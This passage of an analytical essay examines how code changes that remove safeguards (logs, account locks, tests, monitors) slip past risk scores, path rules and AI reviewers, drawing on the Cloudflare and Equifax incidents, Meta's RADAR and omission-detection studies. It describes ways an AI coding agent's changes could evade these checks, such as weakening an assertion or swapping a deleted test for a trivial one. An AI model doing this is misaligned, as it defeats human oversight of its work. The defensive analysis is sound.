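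Cloudflare's recent outages also differed in how quickly the company noticed them. On December 5, automatic alerts led it to declare an incident within three minutes. On February 20, the program began withdrawing prefixes at 17:56, and the first response in the timeline came at 18:13, after failures on the website of Cloudflare's public address-lookup service. If the program worked at a steady pace until an engineer stopped it at 18:46, it had withdrawn about a third of the 1,100 prefixes by the time anyone responded. Tuber and Trumic report that the company planned to add monitoring that detects when deletions happen too quickly or too broadly, and to halt them automatically. The case shows the harm of not having such a monitor, but it isn't evidence of how a reviewer would judge removing one, because nobody had removed one here.

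The breach at Equifax, a US company that collects credit records, shows that an attack can last longer when a monitor isn't working. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for malicious activity. To read encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that identifies a machine and expires on a set date. According to *Data Protection*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. Nobody replaced it, and the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected.

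The attackers got in through a known flaw in web software that Equifax had failed to patch. For about 76 days from May 13, 2017, they ran about 9,000 database queries and sent out the stolen data in small amounts over encrypted connections. On July 29, an administrator replaced the certificate during routine checks. Once inspection restarted, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, and Equifax started blocking the attackers. The breach affected 148 million people.

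A working device probably wouldn't have kept the attackers out, but it could have shortened the attack considerably. The administrator's quick discovery is good evidence of this, though the attackers might have hidden their activity better if the device had been working.

The official accounts disagree about how long inspection was off. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months, which would put the expiry around the start of 2016 if that period ended when Equifax discovered the breach. GAO's figure puts it in the middle of 2016. By either account, the device stopped inspecting encrypted traffic long before the theft began.

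The inspection stopped because of a lapse, so there was no diff for a reviewer to approve, and the case can't show how reviewers judge removals. It does show how long a monitor can be out of action without anyone noticing. The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical parts of its network. An alert that went off whenever the device couldn't read traffic would have exposed the problem on the first day.

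Equifax still had its logs, however. GAO reports that the attackers hadn't damaged or erased the records of their commands on the affected systems, so investigators used these to reconstruct the attack and work out which data the attackers had taken. If the shop had stopped recording logins, it might know that someone had broken into 30 accounts but not which ones. It would then have to warn every customer and reset every password.

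Engineers also need to see what their systems are doing in order to repair them. Cloudflare found that it responds to incidents more slowly when its engineers can't. In both of its 2025 outages, its security systems kept some staff from using the tools they needed. The company has since set up backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in an emergency drill in April 2026.

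### How developers review logging changes

Developers often have good reasons to remove logs. Too many messages slow a program down, cost money to store and make the important ones harder to find. For *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 14,931 logging changes from 240 Python and Java projects and found that 10.5% were removals. They confirmed 735 of these by hand and looked for the reason behind each.

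| Reason for removing the log | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying or reorganising the code | 227 | 31% |
| A change in what the product should do | 128 | 17% |
| A new way of handling errors | 90 | 12% |
| Too many or repeated messages | 59 | 8% |
| Protecting sensitive information | 17 | 2% |
| Other known reasons | 155 | 21% |
| Unclear | 59 | 8% |

Some of these removals were improvements. vLLM, a program for running language models, had two lines of code that recorded incoming requests in full even when users had chosen not to log them, and a developer deleted those lines. The largest group of removals is harder to judge, because developers deleted those logs while simplifying or reorganising code and may have given little thought to who used them. The study doesn't report whether anyone later missed the logs. Cloudflare's engineers lost their limit on runaway patterns during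 similar work.

Reviewers seldom comment on logging. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by AI agents and 3,276 by people. About 2% in each group had a review comment about logging. Among pull requests that changed logging, the share was only about 6%, and bots wrote at least three-quarters of the logging comments. According to the paper, poor logging rarely breaks the build, so CI failures seldom prompt reviewers to look at it.

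When a pull request introduced logging changes, developers or bots revised the logging in later commits about 80% of the time, usually without a written request from a reviewer, so a lack of comments doesn't mean that nobody was paying attention. The researchers counted additions, edits and removals together, so reviewers may examine deleted logs more or less closely than logging changes overall. When human reviewers commented on logging in agents' pull requests, they asked for less logging slightly more often than they asked for more.

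Even when a reviewer objects, the author may not fix the problem. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) studied security concerns that reviewers had raised in OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. In 30–36% of cases, developers acknowledged the concern but did not fix it immediately. In 6–9%, the project eventually merged the change with the discussion unresolved. If a reviewer asks why the shop no longer records failed logins, the developer may therefore acknowledge the concern and still leave the logging off.

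AI agents have trouble deciding which logs to remove. Yuan and colleagues gave several agents 387 tasks based on real log removals. The instructions included the aim of each change and a request to remove some logging, but didn't specify which lines. In 50–65% of the tasks, depending on the agent and model, the agents deleted logging that the projects' developers had kept. This contrasts with the evidence that language models tend to avoid deleting code, perhaps because these instructions asked for a deletion. The developers' choices weren't necessarily the only good ones, and an extra deleted log may have been useless. Nearly all the agents' edits were valid code, so a basic automatic check would have accepted them. The agents matched the developers' choices more often when they could also read the original commit messages and discussions, which suggests that agents can't tell from the code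 alone which logs people need.

### Why a stopped log is a warning sign

Security standards treat the loss of logging as an event to report or record. NIST's catalogue of security controls calls for alerting designated staff when a system fails to record security events. The payment card industry's standard requires companies to record when anyone starts, stops or pauses the logs.

An intruder benefits when there is no record of what he did. Equifax could work out what it had lost only because its attackers had left the logs intact. A full disk, planned maintenance, a careless settings change and an intruder can all produce the same gap in a log, and the gap can look like a period when nothing happened. Most gaps are probably innocent, but someone has to check each one against records kept elsewhere.

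A pull request that turns off a log is easier to check, because its author can explain it before anything is lost. If the shop's developer wants to stop recording failed logins, the reviewer can ask where those events will appear instead. If a central security log already receives them, the change is probably cleanup.

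## Risk scores and rules based on which files a change touches

If a change stops the shop from recording failed logins, a reviewer can ask where they will appear instead, but only if she sees the change. Large companies produce more changes than people can read closely, so some use risk scores or lists of file names to decide which ones need a human reviewer. A change that removes a safeguard can take effect before anyone asks about it if it gets a low score or affects a file that isn't on the list.

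### How engineers build a risk score

Building a risk score takes four steps:

1. Engineers collect past changes and label each one by whether it caused an incident.
2. They describe each change with measurements, called features, such as its size and the number of files it touches.
3. They fit a model, a formula that links the features to the labels as closely as possible.
4. They score new changes with the model and choose a threshold above which a change must wait or get extra review.

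Meta trained its Diff Risk Score on 855,282 changes made in one part of the company between January 2022 and early May 2023 (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*). Of these, 1,981 (0.23%) had caused a serious incident. The engineers considered almost 100 features and kept about a dozen, favouring those that developers could understand and act on.

| Subject | Features |
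|---|---|
| The change | Lines added and deleted, relative to the size of the file; whether it creates new files, or does nothing else |
| Its spread | Number of files; number of people who have modified those files |
| The files' history and importance | Earlier incidents in the same file or folder; use in a critical service |
| The files' contents | Complexity; programming language |
| The author | Whether she created the file; how many changes she has made before |

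The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Abreu and colleagues tested it on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. They also tested a language model that Meta had trained on past changes. It reads each change's title, test plan and diff.

| Share of changes Meta holds back | Incidents the regression catches | Incidents the language model catches |
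|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5%, at weekends | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10%, when the effect on users would be moderate | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50%, in periods such as Black Friday | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch about the same percentage of incidents, so both models are useful. But both miss more than half of the incidents when Meta holds back a tenth of the changes.

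The regression has no feature that describes what the changed lines do. Abreu and colleagues point out that it could give a high score to a change that only adds comments if the same file was involved in an earlier incident. Without such a feature, it also can't distinguish deleting an account lock from deleting a greeting in the same file.

A language model could in principle tell them apart. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* describes a newer version of the score that also highlights the parts of a diff the language model focused on. In the paper's example, the highlighted part has ten deleted lines and one added line, so the model doesn't ignore deletions. However, the highlighting doesn't show whether those lines raised or lowered the score.

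### A 400-line feature and a three-line deletion

Suppose the shop's developers write a new login feature that adds 400 lines across eight files. Another change deletes the three lines of the account lock. A simple score, with weights invented for this example, could work like this:

**total = −9 + 1.5 × log₁₀(lines added or deleted) + log₁₀(files touched) + 1 if one of the files has had an incident before**

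**estimated chance of an incident = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))**

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the total. If the login code has had an incident before, both changes get the extra point.

| Part of the score | 400-line feature | Three-line deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −9.00 | −9.00 |
| Lines added or deleted | +3.90 | +0.72 |
| Files touched | +0.90 | 0 |
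| Earlier incident | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total | −3.20 | −7.28 |
| Estimated chance of an incident | 3.9% | 0.07% |

The feature's score is more than fifty times the deletion's. If the shop sent every change scoring above 1% for extra review, the feature would wait and the deletion would go ahead.

This formula gives small changes lower risk scores whether they add or delete code, and removing a safeguard often takes only a small change. Three added lines that let customers log in through an emailed link that never expires would also get 0.07%, while deleting a 400-line security program spread over eight files would get 3.9%. In a comparison that matched additions and removals on size, this score would show no bias.

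Even a perfectly accurate score could understate the danger of a removal, because it estimates how likely an incident is, not how severe it would be. In the earlier example of a deletion and a payment feature with the same expected harm, the deletion was a tenth as likely to go wrong, so such a score would rate it a tenth as risky. To correct this, engineers would have to train the model on the severity of each incident, or multiply the score by the estimated value of what the affected code protects. Meta's features for critical services and earlier incidents may partly account for severity, but the model is still trained on a yes-or-no label.

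### Predicting incidents without line counts

Some evidence suggests that a risk score can be good without measuring how large a change is. Amazon's Prime Video blocks all releases during major live events such as NFL games, although only about 5% of its changes lead to incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which changes would lead to incidents, so that the company could release the rest. They used 2,980 changes, 149 of which engineers had linked to an incident.

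The researchers gave the model 28 features in three groups. The first described the structure of the changed files, including their length, nesting depth and number of separate paths through the code. The second described the size of the change, including lines added, lines deleted and files touched. The third covered the purpose of the change and any coding style violations.

The best model flagged 78.8% of the changes that had caused an incident, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged had caused one. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates into one number where 1 is perfect, was 0.846. Kurup and colleagues then repeated the test without some of the features.

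| Features in the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.846 |
| All except the size of the change | 0.848 |
| All except the structure of the files | 0.781 |
| Only the structure of the files | 0.809 |
| Only purpose and coding style | 0.743 |
| Only the size of the change | 0.565 |

Removing change size from the features made almost no difference. Size does carry some information, since flagging every change would give an F1 of only about 0.1, but the other features evidently carry the same information. This suggests that a score can be accurate without favouring small changes. A score based on the files' structure could rate the three-line deletion and a 400-line addition to the same complicated file about equally.

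The model still included file length, however, so the result concerns only the size of the change. Deleting the lock could even lower such a score slightly, because it removes one path through the login code. The study also doesn't report results for deletions separately, so a model could do well overall without line counts and still rate deletions badly.

The model may also be less accurate in practice, because the researchers chose the 40 packages with the most reviews linked to incidents and divided the changes into training and test groups without regard to date. Changes to the same files could therefore appear in both groups, and the model may partly have learned to recognise troublesome files. Its F1 was 0.771 on a second dataset, from open-source projects.

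### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta uses its risk score in RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the system that can merge changes without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that the amount of code in a typical change by a person had roughly doubled in a year, and changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

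If the shop's developer worked at Meta, her login change would go through these stages:

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR checks that she has a suitable job and belongs to a team with engineers on call. It excludes drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, open-source code and code that falls under US financial reporting rules. The automatic tests must also be in an acceptable state.
2. **Content.** It compares the change with a list of forbidden phrases, and the names of the files with lists of forbidden beginnings and endings.
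3. **AI review and risk score.** A language model sorts everything in the change into safe and risky categories. The risk score must also be among the lowest 5%, unless her part of the company has chosen another limit.
4. **Approval.** If the change passes, she can merge it at once and a person will review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and if the change meets those too, nobody has to review it at all.

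Meta lets some programs that make fixed, mechanical edits skip both the risk score and the AI review, because engineers have already approved those programs. AI-written changes must usually pass both.

| Source of the change | Usual limit on the risk score | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Approved program making fixed edits | None | No |
| AI job on a list of trusted jobs | Lowest 50% | Yes |
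| Other AI jobs | Lowest 20% | Yes |
| Person | Lowest 5% | Yes |

One part of Meta has relaxed the limit for bots so much that the risk score no longer restricts them, and that part of the company relies on the AI reviewer instead. Approved changes from bots wait for a set time before merging, so that a person can still reject them.

A job here means a set of written instructions for an AI agent, such as how to simplify complicated functions. To qualify, a job must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and people must rarely have rejected or reversed its changes. This test works well for jobs that break things immediately, but less well for jobs that remove safeguards. At the shop's invented rate of 1.8 extra break-ins a year, a job that deleted the account lock would have a 74% chance of causing no break-ins in 60 days. A job that deleted many such locks would probably cause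 one sooner.

### What RADAR counts as safe

The AI reviewer looks for signs that a change is safe or risky, and any risk signal rules out automatic approval. Adams and colleagues list these signals:

| Safe | Risky |
|---|---|
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | High estimated effort to review |
| Removing dead code | Substantial structural changes |
| Adding defensive checks | Bugs or errors in logic |
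| Adding logging | Performance risks |
| Adding tests | Security weaknesses, such as exposed secrets or a way around a login |
| Changing formatting, comments, documentation, imports or static files | |

The list classifies adding a log as safe, but it doesn't mention removing a log or deleting a test. It doesn't mention removing a defensive check either, although the reviewer could classify that as a bug or a security weakness. The only deletion it classifies as safe is dead-code removal.

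The danger from these omissions is limited because everything in a change must fit a safe category. If the AI reviewer recognises that a change removes a log, the change should go to a person. RADAR would wrongly approve it only if the reviewer classified the removal as something safe, such as dead code or harmless reorganisation. That mistake is plausible because developers often remove logs while simplifying code, and a log may look unused to a reviewer that can't see who reads it. Adding "removes a log, test, check or alert" to the list of risks would make the reviewer look for these cases directly.

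Meta treats tests less consistently. Adams and colleagues list "test updates" as safe in the route for automated changes, a category that is broader than adding tests and could include weakening an assertion. But Meta also bars any AI job from merging automatically if its name contains certain words, including "test", so that people keep control of changes to the testing system. This rule would stop a job called "remove old tests" from merging automatically, but a job called "simplify login code" could still alter a test, and its changes would then depend on the AI reviewer's judgement.

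### RADAR's low incident rate

The 535,290 changes that RADAR had reviewed by the time of the study caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them at one third the rate. Meta had loosened the risk score threshold from the lowest 25% to the lowest 50%, and Adams and colleagues saw no sign that safety had worsened.

The figures show that the whole system lets few recognised incidents through. They don't show that replacing human reviewers makes changes safer, because RADAR selects changes that were already the least likely to cause trouble. The earlier test of the Diff Risk Score gives a rough idea of how much selection can matter. Sorting alone produced a riskier half that caused 84.6% of the incidents and a safer half that caused 15.4%, so the safer half's incident rate was less than a fifth of the riskier half's. RADAR adds file lists, restrictions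 on authors and an AI reviewer, so selection could plausibly account for much of the remaining difference.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. For a causal comparison, Meta could randomly select half of the changes that RADAR would otherwise approve, send them to human reviewers, and compare the two groups later. According to a footnote in the study, experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but they were judging very few cases, and in hindsight.

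The number of incidents can be estimated. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* puts the share of changes that cause outages at about two in a thousand. If that is the rate for changes outside RADAR, one fiftieth of it would mean about 20 incidents among 535,290 changes. A dozen safeguard removals that caused harm later, or whose harm investigators blamed on another change, would put the true total more than 50% above that estimate. Adams and colleagues give no exact dates for the changes, so it isn't clear how long any harm had to appear.

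### When the trigger gets the blame

Suppose the shop deletes its account lock in March and nothing happens. In October, another developer adds a page that accidentally lets anyone look up customers' usernames. Attackers collect the names, try common passwords and break into hundreds of accounts. In its incident report, the shop names the new page as the trigger.

In the data for the shop's next risk score, the October change is labeled "caused an incident". The March change is labeled "safe", even though the lock it deleted would have stopped most of the attacks. If many incidents follow this pattern, the model will learn to rate adding pages as dangerous and deleting locks as safe. The Cloudflare outage of July 2019, in which a new rule exposed the earlier removal of a limit, would produce the same labels if only the trigger counted as the cause.

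A removal is likely to be mislabeled when it stays harmless until another change exposes it. How often this happens in training data depends on how the researchers assigned blame. Other removals would be labeled correctly. When Cloudflare switched off its testing tool in December 2025, errors began at once, so the removal was clearly the trigger. And if attackers break into the shop without the help of a new page, there is no later change to blame, so investigators might trace the break-in to the missing safeguard.

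| Training data | How a change gets the blame | Could an earlier removal get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Diff Risk Score | Experts review each incident and identify its trigger | Only if they consider the removal the trigger |
| Prime Video | Engineers link the responsible changes in an incident report | Yes, if the report names the removal |
| ApacheJIT, a public collection | A program traces the lines that a repair deleted or altered | Not if the removal added no lines |

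Meta's labels are probably much more accurate than the automatic ones in most research, as Abreu and colleagues believe. But an expert who correctly identifies the trigger can still leave out an earlier change that made the incident possible. Prime Video's engineers have more opportunity to include such changes, because their reports cover root causes. But Kurup and colleagues describe the changes they collected as those that "directly triggered the incident", so many of these labels may also leave out earlier changes. Neither study reports how often a removed safeguard contributed to an incident, or which label the removal received.

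*ApacheJIT* (Keshavarz and Nagappan, 2022) used SZZ to label 28,239 changes from 14 Apache projects as bug-causing and 78,435 as clean. SZZ can't trace a bug to a change that only deleted lines, so it can never label such a change as bug-causing. If the change stays in the dataset, it counts as clean.

Keshavarz and Nagappan also discarded about half of the 58,124 changes that SZZ had first flagged as bug-causing, partly to avoid mislabeling harmless ones. They acknowledge that stricter filtering makes it more common for a change that did cause a bug to end up among the clean ones.

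A more recent test confirms that these tools can't handle missing code. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 279 small artificial project histories in which the cause of each bug was known. PyDriller, the tool behind ApacheJIT, gave the right answer for 161 of them. But no configuration solved any of the 17 histories with bugs caused by deleted or omitted code. In 14 of those 17, the repair only added lines, and the tools named no cause at all. Artificial histories can't show how common such bugs are in real projects, but these results show that switching to another standard tool wouldn't solve the problem.

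The labels can affect risk scores that companies might use. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) trains a free risk-scoring tool on ApacheJIT and reports interest in it from Uber, Duolingo and Microsoft. The tool's model receives the diff and separate counts of lines added and deleted. Changes that add no lines are never labelled as causing a bug, so the model could learn that all such changes are safe. The paper doesn't test whether it did.

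Pure deletions might still deserve a low score. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* reports that they make up 5.30% of all changes to the Linux kernel but only 0.73% of the changes that developers named as causes of its bugs, so developers blamed them about a seventh as often as their share of changes would suggest. In a smaller collection from many projects, pure deletions made up 9.46% of the causes developers named. The study doesn't give the share of pure deletions among all changes in those projects, but it would have to be unusually high for deletions to look safe there.

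The two results may differ because the smaller collection includes only fixes whose messages clearly identified the change that caused the bug, and that change may be easy to identify when the fix restores deleted code. Like incident investigators, developers can also blame the trigger and overlook an earlier removal. So the evidence doesn't show how risky the average deletion is, and it doesn't distinguish safeguards from unused code.

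Companies that write postmortems could reduce the problem by labelling every change that contributed to an incident. Cloudflare's account of the 2019 outage lists both the bad pattern and the lost protection among its causes, so a model could learn from both. This would take more work than recording a single trigger, and investigators would have to agree on how far back to look.

### Path rules

A path rule is simpler than a risk score and needs no training data. It sets how strictly a change is reviewed by the names or folders of the files it touches. The shop could write:

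```text
auth/**        security team must approve
payments/**    payments team must approve
everything else    one ordinary review
```

The customer login function is in the `auth` folder, so the rule sends the three-line deletion of the account lock to the security team, even though the change is small and its description mentions only customer complaints. This is an advantage over a score that rates small changes as less risky.

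But `MAX_ATTEMPTS` is set in `shared/constants.py`, next to the number of shoes to show on a page. Raising it from 5 to 5,000 removes most of the same protection, yet the rule treats that edit as an ordinary change.

| Change | File | Review under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the account lock | `auth/login.py` | Security team |
| Correct a spelling mistake in a comment | `auth/login.py` | Security team |
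| Raise `MAX_ATTEMPTS` to 5,000 | `shared/constants.py` | Ordinary |
| Delete the lock test | `tests/test_login.py` | Ordinary |

The spelling mistake shows the opposite cost. If the security team gets many harmless changes, its members may start approving them without much thought.

During code freezes, when Meta holds back risky changes, it used to delay any change that touched a set of paths chosen by experts. Abreu and colleagues explain that Meta replaced these rules because they relied on individual experts' perceptions, needed constant updating and stopped harmless changes along with dangerous ones. RADAR still uses lists of file names, but only as one filter among several. The lists are useful because they can stop a change that the risk score and the AI reviewer would both have passed.

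A path rule can also direct attention away from a safeguard. In the newer version of Meta's risk score, the program that highlights suspicious parts of a diff gives every test file a score of zero, identifying test files by matching their names against 16 patterns. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* explains that changes to tests are rarely the root cause of an outage and that developers had complained about useless highlights in test files. The rule doesn't change the risk score itself. But if a developer weakens the lock test and edits the login function in the same change, the program can highlight only the function.

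The shop could fix its rule by moving `MAX_ATTEMPTS` into the `auth` folder or by adding the constants file to the list. Either would work for this setting, but someone has to know that the setting is a safeguard before anyone changes it. Someone also has to update the list as developers rename and move files.

### Scoring a file by what depends on it

Instead of a list, a program can work out which files matter from the structure of the code. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool for checking the work of AI coding agents that gives each module, usually a folder, a risk between 0 and 1:

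**risk = ½ × min(1, changes in the past 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that import it ÷ 10)**

The size of the new change doesn't affect the risk score. Suppose the shop's `shared` folder has had four changes in 90 days and 12 other modules import it. Its risk is 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.6. If the `auth` folder has had six changes and three modules import it, its risk is only 0.3. The formula would therefore draw attention to the constants file that the path rule missed.

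The formula would do worse with a monitor, such as the shop's script that counts failed logins and sends alerts. No other code imports the script, so the second half of the formula is zero. If the script has changed twice in 90 days, its risk is 0.05. Tests have the same problem, because they import the code they check and little or no code imports them. A measure of what a program needs to run will tend to give low scores to safeguards that aren't part of the program's normal operation.

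Assay has a separate check for tests. It records how many tests ran when someone last verified a piece of code, and blocks a change if that number falls, unless a person has approved the code again. In the shop example, deleting the lock test reduces the count from three to two, so Assay would block the change. It would do the same if the developer deleted both the lock and its test, even though the pass rate and coverage would stay at 100%.

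The check would miss the weakened assertion, because three tests still run. A developer could also delete the lock test and add a trivial one to keep the count the same. Tiwari and colleagues report that Assay blocked all nine kinds of cheating they tried, but they wrote the nine scripts themselves and no AI agent took part. Even so, comparing two counts takes almost no work, and it shows the loss of a test to someone who can ask why it happened.

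## How AI reviewers judge removals

Counting tests can show that one has disappeared, but someone still has to judge whether that matters. An AI reviewer may now make that judgement first, and sometimes alone. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that language models have particular trouble noticing what is missing from a text. They should have less trouble when a diff shows the deleted lines, but they can still misjudge lines they have read.

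### Finding missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models, given two copies of a text, could identify which lines or numbers were missing from the second. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and diffs from GitHub pull requests, and the researchers left out about a tenth of the lines or numbers. For the shop's login change, the first copy of the diff would show all three deleted lines, and the second might omit the one containing `lock(account)`, which the model would have to name.

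The researchers scored the answers by F1, the same measure as in the Prime Video study. If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight lines, five of which are actually missing, its F1 is 2 × 5 ÷ (10 + 8), or 56%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
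| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |

No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests. Letting two of the models reason at length before answering raised their average scores by only about 8%, although they wrote thousands of extra words.

Fu and colleagues ran two further tests on three of the models. In one, they inserted lines instead of removing them and asked the models to find the added lines. In the other, they removed lines as before but marked each gap with the words "missing line".

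| Model | Missing lines | Missing lines, gaps marked | Inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7% | 64.9% | At least 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.3% | 46.8% | At least 86.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 46.8% | At least 86.2% |

In these pull request scores, the large gap between the first and last columns probably exaggerates the difference between detecting missing lines and detecting inserted ones. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they were easy to spot in a diff. A fairer test would have inserted plausible lines of code.

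### Whether attention explains the weakness

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the part of a language model that lets it use one piece of text while processing another. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process a token, it computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for each token it can look back to. A better match gives a higher score *s*, and the share of attention that token *i* receives is:

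**exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(*s*) over all the tokens**

A deleted line has no tokens in the second copy, so it has no keys there for a query to match. A marker such as "missing line" puts tokens where the line was, which could explain why it helped so much.

The marker test supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. Marking the gaps also makes the task easier because the model no longer has to search for them and only has to look up what was there in the first copy. The explanation also doesn't account for much of the failure on pull requests. Even with every gap marked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.9% on them, against 97.7% on numbers, so it made many errors that had nothing to do with noticing a gap. Fu and colleagues call the explanation an initial hypothesis.

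Attention can sometimes register an absence too. The formula divides a fixed total among the tokens, so a token that gets a lot of attention leaves less for the others. Suppose exp(*s*) is 8 for one important token and adds up to 2 for all the others. The important token gets 80% of the attention. If another token with a value of 30 appears, the important one gets only 20%, so its influence is strong only when the other token is absent. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a real case in which a pattern of activity inside a model fades if the word "twitter" occurs in the text. Comparing two long documents is much harder, but this case shows that attention isn't inherently unable to represent an absence.

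Newer scores are also evidence against a fixed limit. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a project on making AI tests easier to reproduce, had a coding agent rebuild AbsenceBench from scratch and run it on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. It almost certainly uses the same kind of attention as its predecessor, so better training or more careful comparison must have overcome most of the difficulty on these two tasks.

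On pull requests, however, Claude 4 Sonnet scored either 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on which version of the rebuilt test the researchers used. The score nearly doubled between versions, so the details of the test evidently matter a great deal, and the low scores on pull requests are a poor measure of how well models notice gaps in code. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and AbsenceBench's official page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026, so there are no official scores for the models that review code now.

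### What a model sees in a diff

An ordinary file-comparison program can find every missing line in AbsenceBench almost instantly, and Git does much the same whenever it produces a diff. A model that reads the shop's login change has the three deleted lines in its input, each marked with a minus sign, so it doesn't have to discover that they are gone. The diff helps more than the "missing line" marker did because it also includes the deleted text.

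AbsenceBench therefore gives little reason to think that a model will overlook a deletion in a diff. Even its pull-request task tested whether models could compare two copies of a diff, which reviewers rarely need to do. Models' weakness at noticing missing text should matter more when the removal is outside the code the model is reviewing, or when nobody ever wrote the check.

| What the AI reviewer reads | What reveals the missing lock |
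|---|---|
| The diff that deletes the lock | Three lines with minus signs |
| The login file after the change | Nothing, unless the model expects a lock |
| A later change to the same function | Nothing, because the deletion is in an earlier diff |
| A new login method written without a lock | The old method, if the model compares the two |

In the last three cases, the model has to work out what should be there. Fu and colleagues expected this to be harder than their test, which always included the complete text for comparison. Several studies from 2026 have since tested it.

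### Judging what a text leaves out

The most careful of these studies comes from medicine. Doctors increasingly use AI programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checkers notice when the note leaves out a fact. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact, such as an examination finding, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement.

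Eight designs of checker scored each flawed note and the same note without the flaw. Depending on the design, they gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when a statement had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been omitted. Guessing would achieve 50%. When the checkers were given one note at a time, as they would be in practice, none flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones.

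Rewording the instructions, taking a vote among several answers and using a program to refine the prompt changed how suspicious the checkers were, but did not help them tell good notes from incomplete ones well enough to be useful. Breaking up the task worked better, though it still missed most of the omissions. A model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with many questions about particular facts. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

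Both versions failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere, for instance when the examination section had lost a finding but the conclusion still cited it. The shop's code could mislead a model in a similar way, because the function still counts failed logins after the developer deletes the lock. A model that reads only the new file could take the count as a sign that a limit exists.

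Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as outright errors, so the large gap in this study may be specific to models. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different notes and methods. People also overlook absences in some settings, as the experiment with bar charts showed.

A reviewer can also catch more errors just by flagging more answers, including correct ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this. In the study, models reviewed answer keys, such as a list of all the words in a given set that contain a double letter. Some keys included a word that didn't belong, some lacked a word that did, and some were correct. The smaller models noticed wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

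The researchers then subtracted the rate at which the models objected to correct keys. Wrong entries still raised the rate of objections by 30 percentage points, while missing entries raised it by only 9. The margin of error on the 9-point increase runs from −1 to 20 points, so these models may not have been detecting omissions at all. A frontier model did much better, noticing wrong entries only 1.4 to 1.5 times as often as missing ones. The weakness seems to shrink as models improve, so results from small or old models may not apply to current reviewers.

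### Patches with a piece missing

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested the same weakness on code. They studied patches (proposed changes) that AI coding agents wrote to fix reported problems in open-source projects. Of 154 patches by GPT-5.4, 101 failed the projects' official tests, and 76 of those were missing something they needed.

In one example, the web framework Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false for a certain kind of search. The agent added a check that the value was one of `(True, False)`, along with a test. The patch looks complete, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check also accepts 1. A reviewer has to think of that case, because it doesn't appear in the diff.

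The researchers also made their own faulty patches by deleting one necessary piece from each of several correct patches, which let them control what was missing. In the hardest 15 cases, they deleted a branch, which is code that runs only under a certain condition, but the rest of the program still ran. GPT-4.1 rejected 53% of these patches, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B rejected 7%. Both models rejected all of them when the researchers added a note naming the missing piece, but an empty note didn't have this effect. The models could evidently understand the problem when it was pointed out, but often didn't think of it themselves.

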